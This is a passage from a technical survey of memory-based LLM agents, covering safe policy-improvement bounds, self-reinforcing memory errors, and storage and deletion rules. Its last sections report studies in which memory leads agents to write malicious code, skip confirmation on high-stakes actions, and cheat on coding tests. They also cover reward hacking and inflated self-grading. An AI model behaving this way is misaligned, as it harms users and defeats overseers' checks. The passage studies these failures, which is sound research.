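In training, the learning rate limits how far the weights move, and a small movement usually changes the action probabilities only slightly. A new record changes the model's input instead, and the same weights can produce very different action probabilities for two prompts. In the earlier example with three records, the model uses the search box with probability 0.9 given the first record and 0.2 given the third. If the agent retrieves one record at a time and the third displaces the first, $\alpha$ is at least 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the penalty is 17.6, which is more than the whole range of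 values.

Random retrieval softens the change. A frozen model responds to each record as it did before, so for the same state any change in the composite policy must come from retrieving different records. It follows that

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{t+1},\pi_t) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\mu_{t+1},\mu_t),$$

where TV is total variation distance. In the example, writing the third record changed the retrieval probabilities by 0.3 and the probability of using the search box by 0.13. If a designer gives each new record at most 5% of the retrieval probability and shrinks the other shares in proportion, $\alpha$ can't exceed 0.05, however the model reads its prompt. With top-$k$ retrieval, the right-hand side is 1 whenever the retrieved list changes.

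The theorem measures policy change in the state where it is largest, but most records affect few tasks. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that limiting the average change also limits the possible loss. Suppose an agent retrieves once per task, and let $u$ be the share of tasks on which the new record changes the prompt. The agent behaves as before on all other tasks, so its success rate can fall by at most $u$. An engineer can estimate $u$ without calling the language model by rerunning the retrieval step on recent tasks with and without the record. The comparison should cover the whole prompt, because in MemRL a new record can change how the others are ranked without being selected itself.

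This limit has two weaknesses. A hundred records that each change behavior on 1% of prompts could together change it on every prompt, so the engineer should compare the memory with a fixed snapshot as well as with yesterday's version. The average change can also be small even when behavior on a rare task changes completely, which matters if that task is dangerous.

Limiting the loss is also easier than guaranteeing an improvement, which requires accurate estimates of the current policy's advantages. With two actions, estimating a new policy's average advantage to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 3,000 episodes from one unchanged policy, by Kakade and Langford's inequality. An agent that writes a record after every task changes its policy each time, so it has only one episode from each policy.

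*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) shows that the improvement guarantee holds for a single update away from the policy that collected a fixed dataset. The paper reports no similar guarantee for methods that keep updating on the same data. Even a retrieval agent that makes only one correction estimates its advantages by averaging over similar states, so they are approximate. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration has lacked a version that keeps its guarantee when values are approximate.

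### Limiting how far memory can shift the logits

JitRL, which adds a correction to the model's logit for each action, allows a different kind of limit. Suppose no correction $x_a$ is larger than $\beta$ in either direction. The following derivation is not among the theorems in the JitRL paper:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{p(a|s)\,e^{x_a}}{\sum_b p(b|s)\,e^{x_b}} \;\le\; \frac{p(a|s)\,e^{\beta}}{e^{-\beta}} = e^{2\beta}\,p(a|s).$$

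An action's probability can rise by at most a factor of $e^{2\beta}$, which is about 7.4 for $\beta = 1$. The derivation requires no assumptions about the records, so the limit holds even if their scores are stale or wrong. It also holds no matter how many tasks JitRL has completed, because JitRL always starts from the frozen model. A training algorithm that limits each update relative to the previous policy has no such overall limit, since many small changes can add up to a large one.

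Suppose that in every state, the bare model's total probability of taking a forbidden action, such as issuing a refund without approval, is at most 0.0001. With $\beta = 1$, memory can raise this to at most 0.00074. Over 20 steps, the chance that the agent takes any forbidden action is at most $20 \times 0.00074$, or 1.5%. The 0.0001 bound is hard to check, because "every state" includes states that only the corrected agent would reach.

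One detail of JitRL supports this limit, but others undermine it. Li and colleagues divide each advantage by the largest absolute advantage among the candidates, so no correction exceeds $\beta$.

The lists of settings don't include $\beta$. The largest shift in the worked cases is a drop of 1.23, from 0.95 to −0.28, in the logit for clicking on "Products". If $\beta$ is the same throughout, it must be at least 1.23. At that value, probabilities could rise almost 12-fold, and the limit in the refund example would be 2.3%.

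A more serious problem is that JitRL also considers actions that appear in retrieved records but not among the model's own candidates. It gives these actions a starting logit of 0, which Li and colleagues describe as neutral. But in one version of JitRL, the other logits are log-probabilities, where 0 means a probability of 1. If the probabilities of the model's own candidates sum to 1, a single added action would get half the total probability before any correction. An action that the model alone would take once in 10,000 attempts could become the most likely choice just because it appears in a record.

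The other version, for models whose probabilities aren't available, prompts the model to rate its confidence in each candidate from 0 to 100. These ratings needn't match how often the model would choose each action. The worked cases suggest that JitRL divides them by 100 to get logits. If so, when three candidates have ratings of 100, 0 and 0, each candidate rated 0 would still have a 21% chance of being chosen, because $1/(1 + 1 + e) \approx 0.21$. The limit would then apply to a reference policy that is much more random than the model.

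The prompt for the text games also has a slot for text from memory. If the agent fills it, the reference probabilities themselves depend on the records. For the limit to hold, a designer should compute the reference from a prompt without memory, use the model's real probabilities, and exclude any action the model didn't propose.

The limit also restrains good actions. With $\beta = 1$, an action that starts with a probability of 1% can reach at most 6.9%, no matter how many records show that it is the best.

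Satisfying the trust-region bound as well would limit improvement far more. Corrections of up to $\beta$ can produce a total variation distance of $\tanh(\beta/2)$ from the bare model, which is 0.46 for $\beta = 1$. Keeping this distance below 0.056 requires a $\beta$ of at most about 0.11. The probability of choosing the search box could then rise only from 25% to 29%, and the success rate from 50% to 51.7%.

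### Consulting memory only some of the time

Another limit needs no access to logits. At each step, the agent consults its memory with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise lets the bare model act. If $\pi_M$ is the policy with memory, the agent follows

$$\pi(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,p(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi_M(a|s).$$

This is Kakade and Langford's mixture with the bare model as the old policy. The mixture's distance from the bare model is $\alpha$ times the distance between $\pi_M$ and $p$. Since the distance between $\pi_M$ and $p$ is at most 1, the mixture's distance from the bare model never exceeds $\alpha$ for any memory and any retrieval rule, including top-$k$.

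Small changes at every step can still do a lot of damage over a long episode. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an agent consults its memory at least once in 64% of 20-step episodes, and one bad record may be enough to ruin an episode. It is safer to decide once, at the start. If a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes uses memory throughout, then

$$J = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{bare}} + \alpha\,J_{\text{memory}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{bare}} - \alpha\,(G_{\max} - G_{\min}),$$

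where $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible returns. With scores from 0 to 1 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the memory can lower the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, even if every record is harmful. To get the same limit from step-by-step mixing, the agent would have to consult its memory with a probability of only about 0.0026 per step.

The agent gives up benefits in the same proportion. If using memory would raise its success rate from 50% to 80%, the rate rises only to 51.5%. But the agent can still store a record of every episode, so its memory grows at full speed. Most of those records come from the bare model, which is the kind of data the single-update guarantee requires.

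If the agent chooses these episodes at random, the designer can compare the two success rates and raise $\alpha$ once the comparison shows that memory helps. Even after 1,000 tasks, only about 50 episodes have used memory, and the Hoeffding margin on their success rate is still 19 percentage points. The designer should also hold the memory fixed during the comparison. Otherwise the result is an average over many different policies and may be a poor estimate for the latest one.

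### Following the bare model where records are few

Limits on logits and on how often the agent consults memory apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar situations. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, restrict only the unfamiliar ones. They start from a *baseline*, an existing policy that the learner should not make worse. (Their "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline, and has nothing to do with replacing the end of a return by an estimate.)

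The designer sets a threshold $N_\wedge$. If the data contain an action in a given state fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline does. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

Suppose the shop agent can use the search box, the Orders menu or a sales report, and the threshold is 20.

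| Action | Bare model | Records | Average score | Agent that takes the highest average | Baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search box | 25% | 40 | 0.8 | 0% | 85% |
| Orders menu | 60% | 90 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Sales report | 15% | 3 | 1.0 | 100% | 15% |

If the sales report really works half the time and the other two averages are accurate, the bare model succeeds in 51.5% of attempts. The agent that takes the highest average succeeds in 50%, and the one that uses baseline bootstrapping in 75.5%.

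Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,S\,A\,2^{S}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat\Delta.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat\Delta$ is the improvement that the learner's model of the environment predicts. The designer chooses the threshold, so the theorem applies even when parts of the dataset are sparse.

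However, the first term can be large. One of their tests used a grid with 25 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and returns of at most 1. With a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is about 128, and reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. The case for thresholds as low as 10 or 20 therefore rests on the experiments.

Those experiments are fairly convincing. In the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated datasets and trained policies 100,000 times, then averaged the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary offline learning sometimes produced very poor policies even from large datasets, because a few actions appeared only once or twice and looked better than they were. Baseline bootstrapping stayed at or above the baseline, with slight exceptions when both the threshold and the dataset were very small.

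They also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely tested action but not raise it. It has no safety proof, yet it was safer and more effective in most of the tests. In a retrieval agent, this variant would let a few failures make an action less likely, but a few successes would not make it more likely.

Exact counts are of little use for text because the same state seldom recurs. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted each stored example of an action as $1-d$, where $d$ is its distance from the current state, and ignored examples more than 1 away. Ten examples at a distance of 0.2 therefore count as eight, and ten at 0.9 count as one. A standard deep-learning algorithm performed much worse than the helicopter's baseline. With a threshold of at least 8, the cautious version improved on the baseline in both the average result and the average of the worst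 10% of runs. The theorem doesn't cover these approximate counts, which are also reliable only if nearby states are alike.

The simplest equivalent for a retrieval agent is to add up the similarities of the relevant records and call the model without memory if the total is too low. This is stricter than MemRL's threshold, because a single similar record can pass that one. It also needs no access to the model's probabilities.

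Applying the rule to each action separately does require the model's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds, again for a finite set of states, for a learner that has to estimate the baseline policy from data. An engineer could therefore estimate hidden probabilities by sampling the model repeatedly.

To keep a rarely tested action's probability unchanged, JitRL would have to fix that probability directly and divide the rest among the other actions. Setting the action's correction to zero would not be enough, because raising the other logits would still lower its probability. JitRL currently sometimes gives a bonus to an action with no records instead.

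Baseline bootstrapping delays policy changes until the agent has enough records. An action the bare model takes 25% of the time needs about 80 visits to the same kind of state to collect 20 records. One it takes 1% of the time needs about 2,000 visits, and one it never takes will never collect any. The delay does the most harm when the bare model is poor. In randomly generated environments with a weak baseline, Laroche and colleagues found that ordinary offline learning was safer and did better on average, while their own method was too cautious until the datasets grew large.

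## What happens when the agent's own outputs become its data?

Offline learning theorems mostly assume a fixed set of independent episodes. A retrieval agent's episodes are not independent, because each record can shape later attempts. Suppose the shop agent leaves shipping out of an order total and saves the record. It retrieves that record for the next customer, leaves out shipping again and saves another. After ten customers it has ten records that agree with each other and all come from one mistake.

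Statisticians call such data *adaptively collected*, because earlier results affect which data come next. A surprising amount of theory still applies to them.

### Which bounds survive?

Suppose tasks arrive independently from a fixed distribution. Let $G_i$ be the score on task $i$, and $p_i$ the true success rate of the composite policy that attempts it. This rate depends on all the earlier records. But given the memory as it stood before task $i$, the score averages exactly $p_i$. The differences $G_i - p_i$ are therefore *martingale differences*, which means that each one averages zero given everything that came before it. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to such sequences. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

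$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin is the same as for independent episodes, about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 tasks. However, the bound applies to the average success rate of all the policies in the run. If the success rate climbs steadily from 40% to 70%, the average is about 55%, which is a poor estimate for the latest policy. An engineer could pick one of the 1,000 past snapshots at random, and its expected success rate would equal the average. To evaluate the latest snapshot, the engineer would still need a separate test with the memory frozen.

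Importance weighting remains valid for the same reason. If the agent logs the probability of each retrieval, each weighted score is correct on average given the past, even though earlier scores influenced that probability.

The plain average of a record's scores can be biased. Suppose a record leads to success half the time. The agent tries it once, drops it after a failure, and tries it once more after a success. The record's average is then 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so the expected average is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Among records that get a second attempt, the expected average is too high, at 0.75. The sum of the deviations from 0.5 still averages zero, so the bias comes from dividing by a number of attempts that depends on the scores.

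Pessimism still works here if it uses the wider lower bounds that hold for every possible number of attempts. If the agent writes a record because an attempt succeeded, it must count only later attempts that use the record as evidence for it. The final number of records is also unknown, so the agent can allow the $k$-th record an error probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, since these add up to at most $\delta$. For the 10,000th record, the Hoeffding margin after 40 attempts is then 0.52, compared with 0.39 if the designer had fixed the number of records at 10,000 in advance.

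These results all bound the error in *estimates* of how good a policy or record is. They don't establish whether the policies improve or decline as the memory fills with the agent's own work, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Four rules for storing records

The most detailed experiments are in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds (2,000 tasks), and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic (1,200 tasks). Each memory record contained a task and the agent's output, but no score.

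Under the first storage rule, the memory stayed fixed at its initial 100 or 180 records. Under the second, the agent stored every attempt. The third, "coarse" rule stored only attempts that a language model approved. The fourth, "strict" rule compared each output with the correct answer, to simulate a human check.

| Storage rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
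| Store everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Coarse selection | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Strict selection | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything made EHRAgent and AgentDriver perform worse than they did without learning, while strict selection more than doubled EHRAgent's accuracy. The differences on network traffic are small enough to be due to chance.

The coarse rule for EHRAgent accepted a record whenever the agent declared the task finished. It added about 1,780 new records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly in the whole run, so more than half of the new records were wrong. Accuracy still nearly doubled. Unfinished attempts may be the most harmful examples, in which case even a crude filter helps. On AgentDriver, though, coarse selection did worse than a fixed memory.

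Xiong and colleagues give no error bars. Azuma–Hoeffding margins apply to these figures (about 3 points for EHRAgent), but they cover only random variation within one run. When outputs feed back into memory, an early chance result can affect everything that follows, so a second run might settle at a different level.

### Do agents copy their mistakes?

Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call the *experience-following property*. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output closely resembles the retrieved output. They found a strong correlation between task similarity and output similarity in all three agents, and also when AgentDriver used the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

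The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. The plot shows cumulative averages over the run, and two averages that both drift upwards as memory grows will correlate whatever the cause. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers, so outputs can resemble each other without copying. Kwon and colleagues' count of how often a model reproduced programs from its memory is a cleaner test.

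A replacement test gives better evidence that the errors matter. For each storage rule, Xiong and colleagues ran a variant of AgentDriver that retrieved the same examples, but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. The variant did better from the start. Its lead kept growing under the store-everything and coarse rules. Under the strict rule, the agent gradually caught up and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

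The gap could widen even if errors don't multiply from one generation of records to the next, because as the memory grows, the nearest stored task becomes more similar to the new one, and showing the correct path for it helps more. But under the store-everything rule, performance was flat or falling over time even though the agent was finding closer matches, as one would expect if it kept copying errors.

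Another test added random noise to the paths in a fixed memory. Performance dropped quickly, within 500 tasks. Because nothing new entered the memory, the drop shows the harm that bad examples do directly, without feedback from the agent's own outputs.

### Deleting records that led to failure

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting a record once the agent had retrieved it several times and its average result was below a threshold. They used the same evaluator to decide what to store and what to delete.

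| Evaluator | Deletion by past results | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict | Yes | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Coarse | No | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Coarse | Yes | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

With the strict evaluator, deletion helped all three agents, raising the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67%. With the coarse evaluator, the same deletion rule lowered that agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. Based on the memory sizes, the coarse evaluator approved 983 of the agent's 1,200 answers without deletion and at least 1,015 with it. The number of correct answers fell from 728 to 637, so an engineer who watched only the approval rate would have mistaken this decline for an improvement.

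The rule also relies on averages of a few attempts. EHRAgent's threshold with the strict evaluator was 0.7. A record that leads to success 75% of the time has a 47% chance of averaging below 0.7 after six retrievals, so the rule must have deleted many good records. Accuracy rose anyway, probably because the memory held plenty of substitutes. For a rare task with only one relevant record, the same rule could reduce accuracy.

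Much of EHRAgent's memory was unnecessary. When the agent deleted every record it hadn't retrieved recently, the memory shrank from 1,012 records to 302, but accuracy stayed at about 39%.

Xiong and colleagues tested a change in tasks by sorting the questions into three clusters and presenting them one after another. Performance usually stayed close to that of an agent given unsorted tasks, and AgentDriver with strict selection did better. On EHRAgent, deleting records based only on past results worked less well than also deleting unused records. A record that did well on the first cluster keeps its high average after those tasks stop arriving, but a rule based on recent use removes it. The shift was mild, because the correct answers didn't change and each cluster soon supplied its own records.

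### Errors that outlive the record

Many agents store both episodes and conclusions (rules, summaries and skills), which researchers call *abstractions*. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), Wang and colleagues describe how an error in an abstraction could survive the abstraction's deletion. The agent follows a faulty rule, and the resulting episode contains the faulty action. Later the agent summarises that episode and infers the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. In the shop, deleting the rule "report the item subtotal" would not be enough if twenty stored episodes still show the agent reporting subtotals.

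The proposed remedy is Anti-Persistence, an agent whose feedback on how to use memory fades with age. It keeps episodes and scores but no conclusions, and after each task it discards any guidance it has written.

The experiments tested three open models in each of three text environments, for nine settings in total. Each run had ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and after each round the agent was tested on separate tasks with its memory frozen.

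| What the agent keeps | Mean success after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Episodes, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Episodes only | 53.5% |
| Episodes and abstractions | 49.3% |
| Abstractions only | 49.0% |

An agent without memory averaged about 41%, so every kind of memory helped on average. The 59.9% also reflects a learned choice among four ways of using the episodes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of discarding. A closer comparison used the same temporary guidance and varied only whether the agent stored or discarded it. Discarding was better in all four settings tested. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld, which succeeded 54.7% of the time with discarding, 26.7% with storing and 29.3% with no memory.

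This shows that storing guidance can hurt, but error reproduction is only one possible reason. To look for it directly, Wang and colleagues traced which abstractions were in the prompt when the agent produced each episode, and which new abstractions it later derived from those episodes. They flagged an abstraction as harmful if test episodes that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than episodes that didn't. In most of six settings, abstractions with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than those without one, by up to 55 percentage points.

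The flags are unreliable because an abstraction needed only three retrievals to qualify for one. If the agent succeeds half the time regardless, a harmless abstraction with three retrievals has a 50% chance of being flagged. This noise would tend to hide a resemblance between related abstractions, but task difficulty could create one. Abstractions retrieved for hard tasks could be flagged because those tasks have low success rates, and new abstractions from the same tasks could be flagged for the same reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they lack group sizes and haven't checked the totals against the event logs. They present the result as consistent with error reproduction, not as proof of it.

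They also break the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent summarises an episode with a flagged ancestor, $\alpha$ the chance that the new abstraction is then flagged, and $\eta$ the chance that the agent then stores it. The probability that all three happen is $q\alpha\eta$. A designer can reduce any of these factors, for example by excluding suspect episodes or by checking new rules before storing them. But the formula covers only a single step. Errors would multiply only if each faulty abstraction led, on average, to more than one new faulty abstraction, and nobody has measured that average.

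Two smaller experiments suggest that wrong rules are only part of the problem. On 30 app-based tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without stored skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones, so the incorrect skills did little immediate damage. In a simulated online shop, having a stronger model vet each skill raised the success rate of an agent that stores abstractions from 38.7% to 46.0%, but permanently adding the vetted skills to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A rule that is sound for the task that produced it can be unhelpful for the next one. However, an agent that always discards its rules can't reuse the reliable ones.

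### Does a stronger model solve the problem?

*Hippo* (Song, Wu et al., 2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a long sequence of software tasks. Two existing methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, kept adding entries without merging or pruning them, and after 400 tasks they held 270 and 665 entries respectively. Both methods helped at first, but later the model performed worse with either one than without memory, both on the first 50 tasks of the sequence and on 50 tasks the agent had never attempted.

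Hippo, Song and colleagues' proposed system, had 83 entries at that point. It solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the new ones, 24 and 22 percentage points more than the better of the two methods. For each task, Hippo makes eight attempts with the same memory and compares them before writing anything. It then checks the new lesson against related ones, states when each applies, and replaces any that the new one supersedes.

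Conditional on the memory, the eight attempts are independent samples from a single composite policy, which is the kind of data the offline theorems require. But the method needs tasks the agent can safely repeat.

A version of Hippo that only added lessons solved 72% of the early tasks and 66% of the new ones. Replacing old lessons therefore accounts for 14 points on the early tasks and 16 on the new ones, though these differences are uncertain because each test had only 50 tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd out useful old ones and that the agent keeps retrieving misleading entries. Their experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

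On WebArena's websites, they compared several ways of updating the memory.

| Memory update | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Summarise each attempt, only add | 61.3% |
| Compare attempts, only add | 70.1% |
| Compare attempts, repeatedly rewrite old entries | 54.6% |
| Compare attempts, add and replace (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Repeated rewriting was almost 10 points worse than having no memory. The model could revise and merge its own earlier text at every update, so a distortion in one revision became input to the next. Hippo also deletes text, but it does not reword the entries it keeps.

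An agent can also learn bad habits from attempts that were marked correct. Some WebArena questions have "N/A" as the right answer, so an agent that gives up early can get credit. A judge model flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted attempts as lucky, and 345 of those had given no answer. Two people checked a sample and confirmed 86 of 94 flags. Replacing the judge with plain success and failure labels lowered scores by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website, although this also removed the judge's explanations of what went wrong. The judge had the reference answers for these websites, so the gains there partly depend on information that a deployed agent wouldn't have. In the main software tests, the judge didn't have the reference answers, and Hippo still improved GPT-5.6 from 81.5% to 88.5%.

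*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) found much less damage. With GPT-5-mini in ALFWorld, an agent that stored everything solved an average of 97.5 out of 100 tasks, compared with 86 without memory. Performance showed no sign of decline over a run of 200 tasks. Reddy then added three made-up failed episodes to the memory after every real one. The share of retrieved records that were relevant successes fell from 20.2% to 12.4%, but the agent still solved 95 of 100 tasks, compared with 88 without memory.

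When a rule kept only the 50 newest records, the share of relevant successes in retrieval fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. With a rule that scored records on features such as success, age and redundancy, the share stayed at about 17%. The test favoured this second rule because the made-up failures had the features it penalises. The agents using the two rules solved 94 and 97 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

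Several things could explain why Reddy's agent coped when EHRAgent didn't. Reddy's agent used a newer model on easier tasks and ran for a shorter time. Its records also included the outcome, so the model could see which episodes had failed, whereas Xiong and colleagues' records looked the same whether they were right or wrong. And the experimenter planted the made-up failures, so they test tolerance of bad records more than the feedback loop.

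### Passing credit along chains of records

If records shape later records, a record's value should arguably include what its descendants achieve. MemRL updates only the records that were in the prompt. Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, also keep track of which records were in the prompt when the agent wrote each new one. After an attempt with score $R$, the error for a retrieved record $m$ is

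$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m),$$

where $m_{\text{new}}$ is the record of that attempt. The retrieved record moves towards its target, and an ancestor $d$ links further back receives the same error multiplied by $(\gamma\lambda)^d$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far credit travels. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a parent receives 45% of the error and a grandparent about 20%.

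MemQ averaged 56.2% success on new tasks from five benchmarks of coding and tool use, compared with 53.2% for MemRL and 48.5% without memory. When Liao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, so that credit stopped at the retrieved records, success on new tasks fell by 4.4 to 8.6 points on three benchmarks. Setting $\gamma$ to zero, which removes both the chain and the new record's value from the target, lowered success by only 2.4 to 5.7 points. Counting the new record's value therefore seems to help only when credit also passes back along the chain.

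The convergence theorem applies to a *fixed* collection of records and attempts. It shows that the values settle on a single answer that is the same for every $\lambda$, so passing credit back can change how quickly they settle but not the answer they reach. A version for random batches uses a martingale argument like the one above. It requires the expected update, given the past, to follow the same rule in every round, but in a live agent each new record changes that rule.

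The chain also shows only that a record was in the prompt, so the record gets credit for everything that followed even if the model ignored it. A faulty record can get credit from descendants that succeeded by correcting its mistake.

### When does the loop improve the agent?

In ordinary off-policy learning, the replay buffer is also full of the learner's own output, but bad attempts are still useful. Each stored step contains an action, the reward and the next state. The reward and next state come from the environment, so they are accurate even if the learner's estimates were wrong. The learner uses them to estimate the action's value, and a failure lowers that estimate. But when a frozen model reads a failed attempt as an example, it can become more likely to repeat the action.

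The buffer also stores no conclusions. A learner that bootstraps trains on its own estimates, which is why it can diverge, but it recomputes them from the stored steps as it learns. Anti-Persistence likewise recomputes guidance from the stored evidence. An agent that stores its rules, or repeatedly rewrites them, no longer derives them from the original evidence.

A simple model shows when feedback helps. Suppose the agent retrieves one record at random from those that fit the task. It succeeds 80% of the time if the record is of a success and 20% if it is of a failure, and the bare model succeeds 60% of the time. If $x$ is the share of successes in memory, the success rate is $s = 0.2 + 0.6x$. Let $k$ be how many times more likely the agent is to store a success than a failure. The share of successes in memory rises whenever

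$$k\,\frac{s}{1-s} \;>\; \frac{x}{1-x}.$$

An agent that starts with only successes in memory and stores everything ($k = 1$) drifts from an 80% success rate to 50%, which is worse than having no memory. With $k = 3$ it settles at about 74%, and with a perfect filter it stays at 80%. It needs a $k$ of at least 1.33 to do as well as it would without memory.

The filter matters less if the agent can recognise a failure and avoid repeating it. If a record of a failure still led to success 60% of the time, the agent could store everything and settle at a 75% success rate. The model also leaves out the main benefit of a growing memory, which is that the nearest record becomes more similar to the new task. With strict selection, that benefit kept AgentDriver improving throughout its 2,000 tasks.

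## Which safety guarantees remain when scores are wrong or harm is rare?

Every performance bound in the theory concerns the recorded score, so a valid bound can support a bad policy if the score rewards a shortcut or leaves out a harm. Suppose customers rate the shop agent's work, and the agent discovers that issuing refunds without approval raises its ratings. Even if its records are accurate and its lower confidence bounds are valid, those bounds are higher for a policy that gives away the shop's money.

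*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written policies in a simulated cleaning task. One policy hides any dirt it stands on, and the other carries the dirt to a bin. Over 20 room layouts, the hiding policy averaged a recorded reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0.0, while the carrying policy averaged 23.9 and 3.6. More data would only make the estimates of these nearly equal recorded rewards more precise, and a learner that picked the policy with the higher recorded reward would hide the dirt.

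*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites a definition by Skalse and colleagues of when this can't happen. A score is *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Few practical scores are likely to pass such a strict test, but an audit can give a weaker guarantee. With pass-or-fail scores, let $b(\pi)$ be the share of tasks that policy $\pi$ fails but that the scorer marks as successes. Then

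$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{recorded}}(\pi) - b(\pi).$$

If the recorded success rate is at least 75%, and an audit of randomly chosen tasks shows that $b$ is at most 10%, the true success rate is at least 65%. The audit applies only to the policy that attempted those tasks. An agent that learns to prefer high-scoring actions will also prefer actions that the scorer overrates, so $b$ can grow as the agent learns.

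### When the model grades itself

Deployed agents often have no correct answers to check against, so a language model scores their work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. If an agent is right 60% of the time and approves all its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones, it will record a success rate of 76%. A confidence interval would still be valid for the recorded rate, but more tasks would narrow it around 76% without bringing it closer to 60%.

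They also prove that retrieval can amplify these errors. If the agent draws records with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$, raising a wrong record's score by $b$ multiplies the influence of wrong records by up to $e^{b/T}$, which is about 7.4 for $b = 1$ and $T = 0.5$. When retrieval ignores scores, the amplification depends on how much more a record influences the model when it is marked as a success. This effect may be small for models like those Kwon and colleagues tested, which responded only weakly to rewards in the prompt.

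Adding more judges helped little. In a memory of 300 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.22. Corrections based on the average of three GPT-5.4 models raised it to 0.27, while corrections from a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Asadolahi and colleagues say correction works only if the checker's errors are independent of the original grader's, but their formula supports a weaker condition. If the checker repeats each of the grader's errors at half the size and makes no others, replacing the grader's scores with the checker's removes 75% of the variance in the errors. The proof rules out improvement only when the checker repeats the grader's errors at full size or larger.

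Self-graded memory still helped slightly in a test of writing database queries. Accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% after correction.

### Safety behaviour as memory grows

Memory can also weaken safety behaviour that the score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of software repairs for three rounds and write down general strategies. They then asked it for malicious programs, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

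Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, let agents write notes during harmless chores. In one set, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during tasks such as deleting an old to-do file. In another, the agent updated outdated tests for correct code. New sessions loaded these notes before tasks where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as changing a payment or passing a test that contradicts the specification.

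| Behaviour | Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to write malicious code | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Writes working malicious code | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Skips a check on a high-stakes task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| Skips a check on a high-stakes task | Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 35–58% |
| Cheats on an impossible coding test | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
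| Cheats on an impossible coding test | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

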